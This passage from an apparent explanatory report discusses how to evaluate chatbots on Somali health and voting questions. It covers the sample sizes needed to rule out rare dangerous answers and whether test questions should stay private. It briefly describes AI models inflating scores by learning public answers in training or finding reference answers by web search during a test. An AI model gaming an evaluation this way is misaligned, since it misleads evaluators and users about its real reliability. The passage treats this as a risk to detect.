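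A test that finds no dangerous errors can still miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives 300 Somali health answers and none are dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous.

The fixed standard should determine whether a company may say it supports a language. The comparison with English is more useful for finding the cause of a failure, because it separates problems with Somali from problems with the subject.

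### Public or private questions

If the questions are public, models may learn the answers in training and score better than they would with real users. Burkert and colleagues keep their test questions private and publish only examples and a leaderboard. De la Fuente and colleagues published all their voting prompts in both languages, which makes the prompts risky to reuse but lets anyone check the translations. Outsiders found the mismatched Chinese questions in MMMLU because the questions were public.

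A chatbot with web search might find a published question and its reference answer online during a test, which wasn't a problem for older tests. Even unpublished questions aren't fully secret, because the company that runs the chatbot receives every prompt. But voting rules change, so a memorized answer from 2026 may be wrong in 2028.

A sensible compromise is to publish about a third of the questions with their answers and let independent reviewers inspect the rest under an agreement not to share them. After each election, the team can release the used questions and write new ones with the community groups. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it probably had access to the answers.
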